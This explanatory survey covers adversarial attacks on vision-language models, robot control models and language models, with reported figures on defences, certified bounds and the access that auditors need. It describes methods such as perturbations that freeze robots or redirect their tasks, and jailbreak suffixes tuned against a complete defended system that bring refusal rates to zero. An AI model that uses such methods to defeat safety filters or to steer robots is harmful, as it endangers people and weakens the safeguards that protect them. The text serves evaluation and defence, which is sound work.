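Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model with a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 500 images from each of six datasets. Four datasets contain questions about images and two contain captions. LLaVA's usual image encoder is CLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

They ran two white-box attacks at a budget of 8/255. The single attack used 100 steps of Auto-PGD to raise the loss for one reference answer. The stronger attack used several reference answers in turn, then attacked the surviving images again with more precise arithmetic. The table gives average accuracy on the four question-answering datasets:

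| Image encoder | No attack | Single attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.6% | 12.5% | 0% |
| FARE, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked images | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Encoder with large-scale adversarial training | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| The same encoder, with adversarial training for the rest of the model | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

The single attack missed many failures, probably in part because a question can have several acceptable answers. If an attack makes "sofa" unlikely, the model may say "couch" and still be right. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in pictures, the ordinary model's accuracy under the single attack rose from 6.20% at a budget of 4/255 to 6.52% at 8/255, which is another sign that the search was incomplete.

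A robust encoder recovers a good part of the lost accuracy and gives up little on clean images, but the results depend on how it was trained. The large-scale encoder learned from attacked web images paired with text. An encoder adversarially trained only on ImageNet's labelled photographs did worse than FARE, with 36.6% accuracy on clean images and 10.1% under the stronger attack.

Adversarial training of the rest of the model helped only when the encoder was already robust. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, it lowered clean accuracy to 36.5% and left accuracy under the stronger attack at zero. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) had also combined the two stages, training an encoder from scratch on attacked images and then adversarially training the full model. They reported robustness gains of about 30% in captioning and 20% in question answering over earlier methods.

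Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each image before the ordinary model read it. This raised accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attack averaged its loss over the noise. But they say the benefit doesn't extend to a fully informed adaptive attacker, and they recommend noise only as a defence against black-box attacks.

### Robots that act on altered images

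Vision-language-action models control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements, so a tester can judge an attack by what the robot does.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, looked for image changes of at most 4/255 that make a robot stop, whatever its instruction. The attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know what the user will ask. The attack maximizes the log-probability of the token that ends or prevents movement. It worked 95.4% of the time on OpenVLA, 73.3% on SpatialVLA and 59.8% on π0, compared with 8.3%, 0% and 0% for random noise.

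Ordinary PGD, which optimized the image using a single instruction, succeeded 17.0% of the time on OpenVLA. Using several instructions raised this to 92.0%, even without the researchers' own refinements.

In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the attacker the harder goal of making the robot complete a different task from the one the user requested. They used a budget of 8/255 and applied the same perturbation to every camera image. An existing attack, designed to make the robot reproduce prerecorded movements, succeeded in 46.9% of simulated runs, while random noise succeeded in 0.1%.

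The recorded movements are poor targets because the attack changes where the robot's arm goes, and from there the arm may need different movements to finish the task. Ye and colleagues updated the target movements to suit the positions the robot actually reached. This raised the average success rate to 85.2%, and to 75.9% in room layouts that the attack hadn't used. For one of the five models, success rose from 28.4% to 94.0%. In one scene, three perturbations from the older method matched the recorded movements more closely than the new one did, yet all three failed when the robot ran.

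Defences for robot models also need to be tested with new attacks made against the defended model. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied visible patches, which fall outside the l-infinity limit. On long tasks, patches cut a robot model's success rate to 10.0%, and adversarial training of its image encoder restored it to 85.2%. When the researchers made new patches for the defended model, success fell to 43.8%, erasing more than half of the apparent gain.

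It is less clear whether robots must become less capable to become more robust. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) proves an upper limit on the sum of the two, both measured in nats, a unit of information. For OpenVLA at 8/255, the limit is between 86 and 142 nats, depending on the set of tasks. The model's capability accounts for only about 7.5 nats, so despite the paper's title, the limit leaves plenty of room to improve both.

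### Attacks and proofs for language models

Chen and colleagues tried to find upper and lower bounds on the worst case for text, as verification does for small image networks. They attacked three open-weight language models with 50 harmful requests, and the attacker could add 20 tokens to each request.

The researchers first tested four defences that use no randomness. One filters out improbable text and the other three add text to the prompt. When the researchers prepared the attack on an undefended Llama-3 model, the defended versions refused 98% to 100% of the requests. When they prepared it on each complete defended system instead, every refusal rate fell to 0%. Across all three models, the refusal rate with this second method was 0% for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and defence and 2% for the other.

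Access to the defence mattered more than gradients. In a shorter test of the filter on Llama-3, the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when it accounted for the complete system and 8.0% when it accounted for only the language model. Using gradients to choose the changes lowered success from 88.0% to 42.7%. Chen and colleagues note that many defences aren't differentiable, which makes gradients unreliable. A gradient also describes the effect of tiny changes, whereas replacing a token is a large change.

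Defences that randomly alter the input still had refusal rates of 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues think these figures are far too high, because randomness can hinder the search for adversarial examples without removing them. They add that 20 tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so an attacker should be able to change a safety detector's decision. This second argument is weaker, because a detector is correct to accept a request that really has become harmless, just as a digit classifier is correct to change its answer when the digit changes.

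The lower bound uses a safety detector that scores a request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The defence makes many randomly altered copies of the request, averages the detector's scores for those copies, and rejects the request if the average reaches a threshold τ. In one version, it masks each token with probability β.

Suppose the attacker replaces d tokens. With probability βᵈ the masks cover all of them, and the masked copy is then identical to one that could have come from the original request. If the average score for the original is p, the average after the attack must be at least

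p − (1 − βᵈ)

With β = 0.1, two replaced tokens and p = 1, this comes to 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the defence rejects requests on very slight evidence. Chen and colleagues set τ at 0.000046. In the six cases where they raised τ to 0.1, the average number of replacements they could certify fell to zero.

They tuned the threshold on ordinary chat prompts but have no independent estimate of how many harmless requests the detector would reject. That estimate matters a great deal, because it is easy to obtain a certificate like this for a detector that rejects nearly everything.

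With GPT-4o as the detector and random replacement instead of masking, the researchers certified an average of 2.02 token replacements. They estimate that these short requests keep their harmful meaning after any 2.12 replacements on average, so little improvement is possible.

Another test used padding after each request and certified a Llama-3 detector against an average of 6.41 token replacements. The replacements could fall in the padding or in the request after its first ten tokens. The proof doesn't cover insertions or deletions, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector is safe against six added tokens. Each certificate applies to one request and holds with 99% confidence, based on a million random samples.

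The attacks and the proofs measure different things here, whereas for MNIST they bound the same number from above and below. The attack results give the share of requests that a language model refuses after an attacker adds 20 tokens, while the certificates give the number of replacements that a separate detector can withstand. The language model behind a certified detector could still fail in other ways, and Chen and colleagues say that their guarantees don't certify a whole deployed system.

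### Who has enough access to run these tests

Developers can run any of these attacks on their own models, and outside researchers can run them on open-weight models such as LLaVA, OpenVLA and Llama. Outsiders can usually run only black-box attacks on closed models. They could produce the GPT-4o certificate because it needs only the detector's outputs.

Casper and colleagues argue that this is too little access for a rigorous audit. Auditors who have the weights can run stronger attacks, study the model's internal signals, and train the model further to see whether harmful abilities resurface. Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about training data, methods and the developer's own test results. They warn that a weak audit can do harm if it gives regulators and the public false confidence.

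Developers worry that auditors could leak weights or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest three safeguards:

- An interface could let auditors run white-box methods on the developer's servers without copying the weights.
- Auditors could work on site in a secure room, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.
- Contracts and professional rules could punish leaks, as they do in financial auditing.

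The interface is the hardest to build well. Some internal quantities would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that designing a flexible and secure system is still a research problem.

Others defend black-box tests. Google told European lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more moderate position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examining when auditors need more. Black-box tests work on any design, carry less risk of leaks, and show how the system would behave in practice.

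The case for using gradients is weaker for language models than for image classifiers. Casper and colleagues note that black-box methods are competitive on language models and that people write some of the most effective attacks. White-box methods complement these because they tend to find unintelligible inputs that a person would be unlikely to try. The Llama-3 results suggest that, even without gradients, an auditor could learn a great deal from unlimited queries and token probabilities for the complete defended system. That is still much more access than an ordinary customer has.

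According to Casper and colleagues, AI audits had no widely adopted norms as of January 2024. Developers mostly tested their closed models themselves and chose which results to publish. Some invited outside auditors, but every publicly known outside audit of a leading model had relied on black-box access, sometimes with limited documentation. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors always disclose what access they had. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a 100% refusal rate came from an attack on the complete defended system or from one prepared without the defence.
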